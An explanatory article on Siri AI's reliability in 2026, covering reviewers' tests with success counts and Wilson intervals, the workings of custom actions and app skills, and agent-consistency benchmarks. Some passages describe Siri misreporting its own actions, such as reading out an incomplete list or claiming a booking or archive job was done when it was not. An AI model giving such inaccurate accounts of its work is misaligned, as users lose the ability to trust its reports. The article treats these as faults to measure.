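The same round of updates included watchOS 27.2 for the Apple Watch. *watchOS 27.2 makes Siri AI faster and smarter on Apple Watch* (Chawake, 2026) reports quicker responses and better memory. Apple evidently saw room to improve the speed that davep and others had complained about, although it did not admit a fault by releasing a faster version. Four days after the release, Podfeet still described delays of 5 to 10 seconds with the garage door, but may have noted them before installing the update.

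Apple does not appear to have publicly confirmed the grocery-list fault or announced a fix. For now, owners will have to check whether an update has fixed it by asking Siri for a list and comparing the answer with the list on the screen.

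## Tests that counted successes and failures

Reviews and complaints rarely give the number of requests that worked. A few people have therefore tested Siri AI with a list of requests and reported the results. David Pogue's list is the longest, with 125 requests. He tried them in September, in the week of the public release.

### Pogue's 125 tests

Pogue had used the beta all summer and wanted to see how often the released version "gets things right", according to Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026). He chose the requests himself and later gave two examples, "What's my driver's license number?" and "What are people waiting on me for?" He concluded that Siri is much better than people think.

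Neither that summary nor Jason Snell's article in Six Colors gives a score. Snell mentions "some surprising successes and a few failures". A few failures could mean five, for a success rate of 96 per cent, or 15, for a rate of 88 per cent.

The score would also depend on what counts as a success. The licence question has one right answer, which Pogue can check against his licence. The other question is much harder to mark, because Pogue may not notice if Siri leaves somebody out. People who mark their own open-ended requests will therefore tend to score Siri too high.

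Snell thinks the failures show what Apple needs to work on, especially connecting Siri to more apps, including Apple's own Health app. A missing connection should make a request fail every time, so a tester who tries each request once will find the fault.

Pogue ran his tests in September, so they can't cover the custom actions that developers began testing in November.

A varied list also gives every request the same weight, although people make some requests more often than others. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) admits to having long used Siri only for reminders, timers, music and, when driving, messages. The blogger davep, whose Watch kept failing in September, had similar habits. If Siri failed at timers and reminders but completed the other 123 requests on a list of 125, it would score 98 per cent and still be nearly useless to davep.

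### Apple's demonstrations, repeated at home

In June, Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's keynote with the reviewer's own questions and data. The reviewer used the first developer beta and concluded that Siri did as well as in Apple's examples in nearly all the tests.

The article gives no total, but it describes the results one by one, including some from a week of everyday use. Counting each result once gives 21.

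| Type of request | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Actions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 15 | 2 | 4 | 21 |

The three actions that fully worked were setting a reminder for a ticket lottery, playing a singer's new single and drafting an email to a reader about failing capacitors in old computers. The fourth action involved a shopping list in Reminders. The article does not mention another company's app in any of the four.

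The shopping list is the hardest result to mark as a success or failure. Siri had suggested dishes for a baseball game between Cleveland and Cincinnati, and the reviewer asked for a list of everything needed to make them. Siri created the list, but under chili it included ground beef and left out the beans, tomato sauce and onions. A test that checks only whether a new list appears would count this as a success, even though the list was missing ingredients the reviewer needed.

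Siri was also only partly right about a dessert the reviewer had made for a party. It found the strawberry pretzel salad but dated it to six years earlier instead of the previous month.

The four wrong answers were all specific and plausible. Siri mistook a sports arena in Athens, Ohio, for an art museum in Athens, Georgia. It said a spreadsheet of the reviewer's collection listed two computers, when it listed 49, and the two it named were no longer there. It confused two podcasts with similar names, and it missed a singer's forthcoming festival date in Germany. Cult of Mac points out that Siri cites its sources, which makes checking easier, but the user would still have to open the spreadsheet and count the computers to catch that error.

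After the mistake about the festival, the reviewer "started over with a different question", about a Phoebe Bridgers show in Detroit, and that attempt went well. The table includes both attempts. Leaving out the first would have raised the concert demonstration's score from four out of five to four out of four. The reviewer disclosed the switch, but other testers may not disclose theirs.

Siri did better on Apple's three big demonstrations than elsewhere. Of the 14 results from those demonstrations, 11 were fully right, two were partly right and one was wrong. Of the other seven results, three were wrong, although one of those, the arena, was an attempt at another of Apple's demonstrations. Companies pick examples that show a product at its best, so results from requests that closely follow Apple's script probably overstate how well Siri handles everything else. The everyday results include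 only those the reviewer chose to report.

### How far chance could move the score

Siri got 15 of the 21 results fully right, or 71 per cent. With so few requests, chance could have changed that figure considerably. A Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the score. Over many tests, about 95 per cent of these intervals should contain the true rate.

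The formula uses the number of successes (s), the number of requests (n) and a constant (z). For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96, because 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The square of z is about 3.84.

Centre = (s + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

Half-width = z ÷ (n + z²) × √(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)

The first line in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the results, which pulls very high and very low scores towards the middle. For 15 successes in 21, the centre is 16.92 ÷ 24.84, or 0.681.

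The calculation of the half-width starts with 15 × 6 ÷ 21, which is 4.29. Adding 0.96 gives 5.25, whose square root is 2.29. Multiplying by 1.96 and dividing by 24.84 gives a half-width of 0.181. The interval is therefore 0.681 plus or minus 0.181, or 50 to 86 per cent. If the two partly right results count as successes, the interval is 60 to 92 per cent.

For the actions alone, three out of four, the same steps give a centre of 0.628 and a half-width of 0.327. The true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent, a range hardly more informative than a guess.

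A list of 125 requests narrows the range considerably. If Siri failed five of Pogue's requests, the interval would run from 91 to 98 per cent, and if it failed 15, from 81 to 93 per cent. The interval for actions would still be wide. If 30 of the 125 requests were actions and three of those failed, it would run from 74 to 97 per cent.

These intervals account only for chance. They are valid only if the requests are a fair sample of what people ask and one result doesn't affect the next. Cult of Mac's test met neither condition, since the reviewer picked the requests and the shopping list depended on dishes that Siri had suggested. The test also used a beta from June, so its results might not apply to the version people had in November.

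### Other fixed lists

Nick Heer avoided choosing favourable requests by reusing an old list. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) describes how he tested the first developer beta with requests he had first tried in 2018. One was "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office". The older Siri had always had trouble with "near my office", but the new one handled the request flawlessly.

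Heer had settled on the list eight years earlier, so he couldn't have picked requests to suit Siri AI. But an old list can include things people don't ask for. One request was for a table for two at a restaurant in San Jose, a kind of booking Heer had tried only for this experiment.

Other lists are much shorter. Grabham (2026) compared Siri and ChatGPT in July in *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* gave Siri five tasks that its writer normally gives to ChatGPT's voice mode, and the writer was surprised by how good Siri was.

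Such comparisons can show what an answer looks like, but they are too small to give much evidence about reliability. An assistant that succeeded ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of 72 per cent, and one that succeeded five times out of five could have a rate of 57 per cent.

### Scores for earlier versions

Readers may be tempted to compare a score for Siri AI with two older sets of figures, one of which comes from Apple. In March 2025, when Apple delayed the personal features it had promised for Siri, Bloomberg reported that an Apple executive named Walker had explained that the company found the technology worked properly only "two-thirds to 80% of the time". Walker added that competitors might have released features in that state or worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the report, thought that failing between a fifth and a third of the time was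 unacceptable in a consumer product.

Apple's figure covered only the delayed features, which were among the hardest things it wanted Siri to do, while Pogue could ask anything he liked. A score of 90 per cent on Pogue's requests would therefore not show that Siri AI had improved by 10 points or more since Apple's tests. It is also unclear from the quoted remarks what "properly" meant or how many requests Apple tried. The range in Apple's figure might reflect different features, or different versions of the same one.

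The other figures come from Loup Ventures, an investment firm that tested the older Siri with 800 questions in each test. Siri answered 78.5 per cent correctly in 2018 and 83 per cent in 2019. With 800 questions, the 95 per cent interval is less than six points wide, so chance affects these results much less than those of the 2026 tests.

Scores from 2019 are hard to compare with Siri AI's because the assistant had a different job then. Siri didn't offer to find a friend's restaurant tip in an old text, so testers could not fairly have marked it down for failing to do so. If Siri AI also scored 83 per cent, but on a list full of such requests, it would be far more capable than the Siri of 2019.

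In a test from January 2025, Paul Kafasis asked Siri who had won each Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, and it got 20 of 58 right, or 34 per cent. One Foot Tsunami's *Not So Super, Apple* (2025) gives the software version, links to all the answers and explains that Kafasis checked the winners against Wikipedia and ESPN. The test covered only one type of question. Siri may have become worse at some things after 2019, but the fall from 83 to 34 per cent probably has more to do with the questions than with any decline in Siri.

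### What a single try misses

Suppose Siri carries out each of 125 requests nine times in ten, and the failures are random. Someone who tries each request once will record about 112 successes and 13 failures, and will probably conclude that Siri can do the 112 and can't do the 13. In a second run, about 11 of the 13 failures will work and about 11 of the earlier successes will fail, so the score will hardly change even though almost all the failures are new.

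A high score on Pogue's list would not contradict Persaud's article for BGR, because she complained that Siri sometimes gives no response on the first try, not that it couldn't do a particular thing. Any one of her requests would usually pass a single test. Snell's remark about unconnected apps suggests that at least some of Pogue's failures were the kind that happen every time.

Retries can also hide the problem. A tester who gets no answer is likely to ask again, and may record only the second result. If Siri responds nine times in ten and the tester allows one retry, 99 per cent of requests will pass. That fairly measures whether a user willing to ask twice gets an answer, but a tester interested in consistency has to count the first try.

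The older Siri repeated some wrong answers and varied others. When Kafasis tried some of the Super Bowl questions on a newer iPhone beta and on a Mac, he got the same wrong answers. Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025) followed up with a question about a high-school championship in North Dakota. In a passage that Tsai quotes, Siri with ChatGPT switched on named different winners and losers each time, all of them wrong. A test that asked each question only once would not have distinguished these two kinds of error.

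The easiest way to improve the existing tests would be to run them twice, since Pogue already has the list of requests. If different requests failed the second time, the BGR complaint would look like a general problem.

### A test that would measure consistency

Researchers already measure how often an AI agent succeeds at the same task on every one of several attempts, and an iPhone owner could do something similar on a small scale. The owner might write down 20 requests in advance, ten questions and ten actions, with half of the actions in other companies' apps. Trying each request on five days, on both an iPhone and an Apple Watch, and over both Wi-Fi and a mobile connection would give 20 attempts per request and 400 in all.

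The tester should know the right answers beforehand. The easiest way is to plant them, for example by making a grocery list with 12 items or sending an email with an invented booking number. If Siri then reads out 11 items, the tester knows it missed one. For actions, the tester should check in the app what changed, because Siri's reply may be wrong about what it did. Deleting the new event or message before the next attempt prevents leftovers from confusing the results, and starting a new conversation prevents Siri from repeating an earlier answer.

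University of Georgia's *Siri AI Hands On* (2026) describes an iPhone that took a little over a week to index its contents after upgrading to the developer beta. It would therefore be safer to wait two weeks before testing personal search. A software update during the test would be a reason to start again, or at least to report the results for the two versions separately.

Shuffling the order of the attempts would also help. If the tester always used Wi-Fi in the morning and a mobile connection in the evening, failures caused by busy evening servers could be mistaken for the effect of a weak signal. With a mixed order, 190 successes in 200 attempts on Wi-Fi and 170 in 200 on mobile would be good evidence that the connection makes a difference.

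Tests could also vary the wording of requests. Podfeet types requests without capitals or question marks and finds that they still work, so changing the words would be more useful, especially for requests like the Telegram messages that Siri sometimes refused to send.

The tester should record the type of each failure and count clarifying questions separately, not as failures. When the reviewer in the University of Georgia's article asked for a text message, Siri asked whether to use Apple's Messages or Meta's Messenger. Answering takes the user a few seconds, but that is better than Siri choosing the wrong app.

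The design above needs 40 attempts a day on each device. If many of the requests are complex, they could exceed the leaked free limit, and the tester would have to pay for more or spread the test over a longer period.

Even then, 400 attempts would be better at exposing an unreliable action than at proving one reliable. If Siri succeeded at a request 20 times out of 20, the lower end of the Wilson interval would still be 84 per cent, or about one failure in six. Raising it to 99 per cent would take 381 successes in a row at that one action. A reviewer is unlikely to place 381 real pizza orders, but a developer who can send practice orders to a test version of the shop has a better chance of measuring reliability that precisely.

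## How Siri AI carries out an action in another company's app, and where it can fail

In an example from Apple's developer documentation, somebody asks Siri to "send my favorite sneakers to my partner" and names a messaging app. Siri finds the sneakers the person has saved as a favourite in another app, works out who the partner is, looks them up in Contacts and sends the details in the messaging app. Viticci (2026) quotes the example in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, an article on the first 27.3 beta.

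Siri has to hear the request, choose the apps, choose the actions, identify the sneakers and the partner, run the actions and report the result. For a complicated task, it may also load an app skill. The steps can overlap, because Siri may need to search for the sneakers before it can tell which app they are in.

Each fault that reviewers and users reported could occur at one or more of these steps. Matching a fault to a step is inference, because the reviewers were using the public beta and did not diagnose causes.

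### Custom actions and schemas

When Siri AI launched, people could ask for an action in another company's app in their own words only if the action matched one of Apple's schemas, which Apple groups into domains such as mail and photos. The June guidance in Apple's *App Intents updates* was to make an app's actions and content conform to a schema in one of these domains. An app that didn't fit could offer an App Shortcut, which the user starts with a set phrase that includes the app's name. Morgan (2026), in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, argued that this approach was never going to work because "Apps do not fit into pretty little boxes."

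In the Developer Preview, developers can mark any of their own actions as a tool, which the language model can choose by itself when it seems to fit a request. *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026) compares this with how coding assistants such as Claude Code use outside tools. An app now has four ways to work with Siri.

| Route | What the developer supplies | How the user asks | Open to customers |
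|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | An action of a type that Apple has defined | In their own words | Yes |
| App Shortcut | An action and a set phrase | With the phrase, including the app's name | Yes |
| Tool | Any action, with a name and description | In their own words | From spring 2027 |
| App skill | Written instructions for combining tools | In their own words | From spring 2027 |

According to Voorhees, Apple told developers at an online session that schemas still give them the best chance of getting Siri to respond, because Apple has already made sure that schemas work. With a custom action, Siri has much less information and has to rely on the name, description and list of details that the developer wrote, which some developers will write better than others.

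At another session, on 5 November, a developer asked why existing actions don't become available to Siri AI automatically. Apple's engineers replied that such actions could work for obvious requests but fail when people phrased their requests unusually. Developers therefore have to opt in, which Apple hopes will encourage them to test first. Gubarenko (2026), who published notes on these answers in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*, warns that the notes might contain some inaccuracies.

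An action looks inconsistent to a user if it works with one wording and fails with another. Custom actions may well be less consistent at first than the actions in the public beta, whose schemas Apple has tested itself.

The sneakers request probably uses both kinds of integration, because Apple has defined an action for sending a message, but a pair of saved sneakers might not fit any schema. If so, the step Apple has tested most is sending the message, which the user can't easily undo. Ordering the sneakers would not have the benefit of that testing if the shop had to write the ordering action itself.

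### Hearing the request

Suppose the sneakers are in a shoe shop's app on an iPhone. The phone has to wake and recognize the words before the shop's software is involved. If it doesn't respond to "Hey Siri", or doesn't register the command because of the speaker's accent, the user gets no response, and the shop can't fix the problem.

A misheard word can be harder to notice. If Siri hears "speakers" instead of "sneakers", the request still makes sense, so the language model may not correct the mistake. Siri might then tell the user that there are no favourite speakers, or send the partner a link to a pair from an electronics shop.

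Persaud's complaint that the wrong device answers becomes more serious with custom actions. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers said that an action requested on an iPhone does not automatically run in a company's Mac app. The reverse is presumably also true. If a Mac answers a request for sneakers but the shop's app is only on the phone, Siri may find none, and the user may blame the search. The engineers advised building the actions into the app on both devices.

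The Apple Watch may matter less for now, because in the notice Tsai quotes, Apple offers the preview in the 27.3 betas for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro but doesn't mention the Watch. It is unclear whether a Watch could pass a request for a custom action to a nearby phone.

### Choosing the app

Apple allows each app up to 40 tools, so an iPhone with 50 apps could have 2,000 tools, many with similar names. Siri therefore considers only some of them for each request.

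Gubarenko reports that a custom action is available to Siri when the user names the app or has it on the screen. It is also available when a search returns some of the app's content or when the app has a Live Activity, the panel that tracks something in progress such as a delivery. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) also lists apps that are already part of the conversation with Siri.

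In Apple's example, the user names the messaging app but not the shop. Unless the shop's app is open, Siri can probably reach it only by searching for the sneakers and finding them there. If that search failed, Siri would not find the sneakers or have the shop's actions available. It would probably tell the user it can't help, even though the shop's app is installed and has a suitable action.

Siri chooses an app differently when the action fits a schema. If the user doesn't name a messaging app, their history helps Siri choose one. Developers can add to this history by telling the system when someone sends a message manually in their app. Siri could still pick the wrong app for someone who messages colleagues in one and family in another, unless it asks first, as it did in the University of Georgia's test.

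The engineers did not describe a setting that lets users choose a default app for custom actions, so a user with three pizza apps may have to name one every time or open it first.

Even when Siri uses the right app, the developer may not have made the information available to it. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* describes a summer beta in which Siri could read a Tesla's remaining battery from the Tessie app but apparently not from Tesla's own app. Another writer at the site had no success with a different electric car. An owner who asks about "my car" has no reason to know which apps give Siri this information, so the result can look random.

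### Choosing the action

Once an app's tools are available, Siri compares the request with each tool's name, description and parameters (the details the tool needs). The engineers advised developers to expose only the actions people need and to give each one a single job, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart.

The shoe shop's app might have one action that shares a product and another that buys it as a gift. "Send my favorite sneakers to my partner" could describe either. In Apple's example, the request names the messaging app, which makes clear that the user wants to share the product. If the user leaves that name out while looking at the shop's app, Siri might start a gift order, and unless the app asks for confirmation, the user might not notice the mistake until a receipt arrives. The shop could reduce the risk by describing each action clearly, for instance by stating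 that the gift action charges the customer's card.

Podfeet's occasional trouble with Telegram may have started at this step, if Siri failed to connect the request with an action it had used before. The same failure might lead Siri to tell the shoe shop's customer that it can't share products, which would be annoying but harmless.

Some companies have to describe actions for apps they have never looked at. GoodBarber's platform runs thousands of apps, including those of radio stations, sports clubs and pastry shops. In GoodBarber's *Our customers had already told us what Siri should say*, Dominique Siacci explains that the company has to decide for all of these apps at once what an assistant can reach, what to call it and what answer to return. It didn't ask the owners to fill in a form, because an action that depended on the form would be empty until they did. This saves the owners work,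 but a description general enough for both a radio station and a pastry shop may give Siri little help in either.

### Identifying the sneakers and the partner

Siri next has to identify which sneakers and which partner the user means. In the preview, it can search for the sneakers in the content the shop has added to the Spotlight index. If the shop has added its catalogue but not the customer's favourites, Siri may find hundreds of sneakers and have no way to tell which pair the customer likes.

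Siri can't always talk about an item that is in the index. *Teaching Siri to talk about your favorite walks in Walk Mate* (Degirmenci, 2026) describes work on an app for saving walking routes. People could already find their favourite walks in Spotlight and tap to open them, but Siri couldn't read out a walk's name until Degirmenci marked the name as a property, a field that an app makes available to Siri and to Apple's Shortcuts app. Likewise, a customer might see the sneakers in a Spotlight search even though Siri can't talk about them.

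Degirmenci also had to decide what other apps would receive. When Siri passes a walk to Maps, the app supplies the starting point but not the whole route. *WWDC26 Sessions*, a summary of a talk from Apple's June developer conference, describes a feature that lets apps share content this way. If the shop supplies only a product name and a link, the partner might open the link and see the sneakers in the wrong colour. Siri would have done what the user asked, but with incomplete information from the shop.

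A person can also have several favourites, and Siri might ask which pair of sneakers to send, choose one without asking or send them all. Adorno's random book titles suggest that Siri sometimes offers a result when its search has found nothing suitable. The user has a chance to notice such a mistake in an answer before anything happens, but when Siri carries out an action, it may send the wrong sneakers before the user can notice.

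The partner is a different problem, because the shop has no record of the user's relationships. Siri has to work out who the partner is and find that person in Contacts. If the user has never recorded the relationship, Siri may have to ask. Siri similarly failed to find Tim Cook in photos that Pogue had never labelled. An outdated label is worse than a missing one, because Siri could send the sneakers to a former partner.

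According to the engineers, custom actions can take several details from one spoken sentence and work out the units. In their example, Siri can turn a spoken flight search into a structured request, which would save the user from answering a series of questions. Handling several details at once also gives Siri more chances to get one wrong, and the user could easily miss an error such as a wrong flight date.

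### Loading an app skill

The part of Siri AI that organises these steps is named the "agentic planner" in iOS 27's code. In the 27.3 beta, it can read skills, which are instructions that developers write in Markdown, a simple text format. Apple follows an existing format for skills, which Voorhees notes users of coding agents may already know. In its documentation, Apple suggests that developers explain which action to use for each step, in what order, how to tell similar items apart and what not to do.

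Viticci found four new entries for the planner in the beta's code. `available_skills` lists the name and description of each skill Siri can choose from, but not its full text. When a skill looks useful, `view_skill` loads its instructions, and `activated_skill_instructions` holds them for the current turn of the conversation. `get_skill_response` receives the skill's result or a follow-up question.

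The shoe shop could supply a skill called "Share saved products". At first, Siri would have only this name and a one-line description. If Siri loaded the skill, it would get instructions to search the customer's favourites, not past orders, and to ask the customer when there are several pairs. Siri could then ask "Which pair?" before sending anything.

With this arrangement, Siri doesn't have to read every app's full instructions for every request, which would be slow. But it has to decide from a short description whether a skill is relevant, and it may wrongly decide not to load one. Because Siri can also combine actions without a skill, it might then search past orders and send a pair that the customer returned last year. The user would see a normal message and not know that the shop had written instructions to prevent this.

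Siri may not follow a skill's instructions even after loading them. According to Gubarenko, the engineers emphasised that a skill does not guarantee the order of the steps or stop Siri from calling an action directly. If three steps must always happen in the same order, they advised developers to combine them into a single action. A shop that needs to check its stock before charging a card would therefore put both steps in one action, so that its own code always runs the check first.

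Siri can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill, which is plenty for the sneakers but could be too few for a long list. Apple's notice gives the example of archiving files that nobody has opened for more than a year, and many people have hundreds. If an app's action handled one file at a time, Siri might archive 32 and stop. The user might not notice that the rest were left if Siri simply reported that it had archived the old files. The engineers recommended actions that accept many items at once, which would avoid this problem.

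The first 27.3 beta also contains three skills from Apple, including one on selecting and editing text in Notes. In the skills for managing files, Apple explains its actions by comparing them with bash commands, which programmers type to control a computer and which language models have presumably seen often in training. Apple, then, found that Siri needed written help with some tasks even in Apple's own apps.

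### Running the actions

After Siri chooses an action, the app's own code carries it out. That code can fail if, for example, the user has been signed out of a messaging app or a shop's website is down. A better language model would not prevent either failure, but Siri still has to tell the user about it.

The app doesn't need to open on screen. A developer can put the action in an extension, a small separate part of the app that the engineers said generally starts faster, though they didn't guarantee its speed. Heer waited several seconds for audio to pause, so some custom actions may also be slow, particularly those that contact both Apple's servers and a shop's.

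Custom actions do not work offline in the preview. Siri sends the details of the request and the tools to Private Cloud Compute for processing, even when the action only changes something on the phone. A custom action to tick off an item in a to-do app could therefore fail in a basement with no signal, even though the user could still tick it off by hand.

The connection could also drop after the messaging app has sent the message about the sneakers but before Siri has told the user. To the user, this would look like the silences Persaud described, and asking again could send a duplicate. A second message does little harm, but a shop's code should be able to recognise a repeated order.

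Some actions, such as getting a restaurant to confirm a table, take minutes. In June, a developer asked on Apple's forum, in *App Intents*, how an app should handle an action that it acknowledges at once but finishes later. Apple's June session covered long-running actions that can handle being cancelled. The wording of Siri's first reply will matter, because a diner who hears "I've booked a table" when Siri has only asked for one may turn up without a reservation.

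### Reporting the result

Siri can misreport an action that it carried out correctly, as happened with the grocery list. In the sneaker example, it might say that it had sent three favourite pairs when it had sent two, or that it had sent a message when the app had only saved a draft. The user would have to open the messaging app to find out.

From iOS 27.3, developers will be able to customise how information from their apps looks in Siri. This could also help users catch errors. If the shop's panel shows the photo, size and colour it has on record, the customer can spot the wrong pair even if Siri's spoken summary is vague. The panel won't help somebody who is driving or has the phone in a pocket.

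Mistakes from earlier steps often show up only at this point. If Siri says it can't find any sneakers, it may have misheard the word or answered on the wrong device, or the shop may never have indexed the favourites. A developer can rule out some of these causes by looking inside the app.

### Who can use the preview

Developers can try custom actions and skills in development builds, the unfinished versions of an app that they run on their own devices. They can also share them through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing test versions, but only with internal testers, members of their own team.

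Testers need a device that supports Apple Intelligence and is set to one of Siri AI's languages. The engineers said that skills and custom actions have no extra restrictions on older supported phones, such as the iPhone 15 Pro. Radar Digital reported that children under 13 cannot use Siri AI and that Apple has not yet finalized the terms for apps that use these features.

Internal testers can find bugs, but they aren't typical customers, because they know what the app's actions do and probably what the team calls them. A tester at the shoe shop may ask Siri to "share a saved product", while a customer asks it to "show Sam those trainers I liked". If all the testers use the team's vocabulary, the action could seem far more consistent in testing than customers will find it.

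Developers in the European Union can't even test their apps with Siri AI on an iPhone or iPad. Tsai quotes Rui Carmo, who saw no "glimmer of hope" of using it on iOS in the EU and found Apple's announcement "vaguely insulting". Developers there can presumably still test an app that also runs on a Mac or the Vision Pro.

A Mac is a poor substitute for testing how people use a phone, because they are more likely to use a phone while walking or to lose the signal halfway through a request. A European company with customers abroad, such as a Berlin shop that sells to Americans, may have to release actions that its own staff have never tried on an iPhone, or find a colleague abroad to test them.

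### What Apple's tests measure

Apple offers developers two kinds of test for Siri actions. Apple's *App Intents Testing* describes a framework for checking actions, entities and searches, and how they work with Siri and Spotlight. The engineers recommended starting with this framework because it covers behaviour that should be the same every time. The shoe shop could use it to check that the sharing action runs, that a search for favourites returns the right products and that those products reach the Spotlight index.

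Siri Evaluations then test the language model's choices. The developer writes scenarios, and the evaluation checks whether Siri chooses and calls the right tools or skills. Apple has a separate framework that uses a second language model to judge the quality of the reply.

The shop might write 60 versions of a request to share saved sneakers. If Siri chose the sharing action for 57 of them and the gift order for three, the developer would know which wordings to look at and could rewrite the descriptions of the two actions. Running the same requests again would help show whether those three wordings always fail or only sometimes.

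An app that passes both kinds of test could still be affected by some of the reported faults. As the engineers described them, the tests do not cover whether a device wakes, which of two devices answers or how well Siri understands an accent. Checking which tools Siri calls would also miss cases where Siri gets a correct grocery list but reads out only part of it. Tests may not reveal faults that appear only with real customers' data, because a developer's test account may have five favourites while a customer has 200, including some no longer on sale.

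Test results can also go out of date. Siri chooses custom actions on Apple's servers, so Apple could presumably change the model without any change to the app. A shop that tests in December and releases its action in April would be wise to run the evaluations again, but the engineers didn't say how often to repeat them.

They also had no definite answer when asked whether evaluations and usage limits apply to the developer or to the end user. If each scenario counted toward the developer's daily allowance, testing 60 wordings ten times each would use 600 requests, so many small developers would probably test less.

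### Developers' reactions

Most of the reactions Tsai collected were enthusiastic. Greg Pierce thought the change sounded amazing and had not expected it until Apple's next annual developer conference. Steve Troughton-Smith said Apple had built exactly what he was looking for, and pointed out that other companies' agents could use the same skill files. This could give developers another reason to write them well.

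Anders Borum was also very happy with the change but wanted a way to make an action available only to Siri AI. He said the same action often works well in both Siri and the Shortcuts app, but sometimes a developer wants a different one for each. In Shortcuts, a person sets up an action in advance and can look through its options. Siri has to fill in those options from a spoken sentence, so a simpler action may be more reliable.

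These are opinions about the design, mostly from the first days of the preview. No developer appears to have published counts from the preview by early December, such as how often Siri chose the right action or how many attempts got no response. Developers who run Siri Evaluations will have some of these figures for their own apps. Readers would learn more about custom actions from a few published results that list the request wordings and the beta version than from further reviews of the public beta.

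## Controlled experiments on AI agents that use apps

Until developers publish such counts, the closest evidence comes from experiments on other AI agents, which use a language model to work through a task in several steps. Some agents call an app's functions, as Siri AI does, while others look at the screen and tap it as a person would. Researchers write the tasks in advance, usually reset the apps before each attempt, and check the result against a fixed standard. None of these experiments tested Siri AI, but they measure several of the problems its users describe.

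### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. The agents handled customer service for an online shop or an airline. They could call functions to look up orders, process returns and rebook flights, while another language model played the customer. An attempt succeeded only if the company's records ended up exactly right and the agent had told the customer everything necessary.

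To estimate pass^k, researchers have the agent attempt each task repeatedly and count the successes. For each task, they divide the number of ways to pick k successful attempts by the number of ways to pick any k attempts, then average the results over all tasks.

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If a request succeeds in eight of ten attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 is 28 ÷ 45, or 62 per cent. Of the 120 possible groups of three attempts, 56 contain three successes, so pass^3 is 47 per cent.

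Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can test ten versions and keep one that works, but someone ordering a pizza can't place ten orders and keep the best.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 in the shop, the chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts, was below 25 per cent. If every task had had the same 61 per cent chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2 per cent, so some tasks must have worked almost every time and others almost never. The drop from 61 per cent to below 25 per cent shows that GPT-4o was also inconsistent when it repeated the same task.

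### Consistency in 2026

Newer models succeed more often on a single attempt. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 succeeded at 85 per cent of a larger set of customer service tasks when it worked by text.

Consistency has improved less. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each five attempts at every task. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 that contained errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and working with files. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. A task that always works scores 1, one that works four times in five scores 0.36, and one that works half the time scores 0.

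All 15 models scored low, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but consistency does not imply success, since a task that fails every time also scores 1.

Most of the models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. The models differed much more in handling reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Apple's engineers also warned developers about unusual phrasing.

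In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 per cent of tasks, but succeeded every time on only about 36 per cent. On the other 42 per cent, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. They also ran three models three times on each task.

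| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The last column is the single-attempt rate cubed. The real figures are far higher, again because each model nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed at others. So an owner whose grocery order has gone through three times can expect better odds on the fourth than the model's average suggests.

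Language models choose their words partly at random, which can make their results inconsistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues switched this randomness off in three smaller models. Two became more consistent and one became less so, and all three still failed at some tasks they had previously completed. Rabanser and colleagues also saw results vary with the randomness off, so Apple probably couldn't make Siri AI consistent just by changing that setting.

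*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them in all five, so a single run can't show how reliably it completes a task.

### Agents on phones

This year's phone experiments mostly gave each agent one attempt per task, so they measure success rates but not consistency. For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 apps for a simulated iPhone and filled them with a fictional owner's data. A food order in one app produces a charge in the owner's banking app and a receipt in their email. Six models tried 133 tasks, once with screenshots alone and once with screenshots plus a text list of the buttons and labels on the screen.

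Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. It completed 52 per cent of the tasks with the text list and 26 per cent from screenshots alone. It completed 82 per cent of the tasks in a single app but 37 per cent of those that involved two to eight apps. Many of the tasks it failed were nearly complete, since on average it met 81 per cent of the criteria for a task. For example, the user might get a note that compares a restaurant order, the bank charge and the emailed receipt but omits one of the three amounts.

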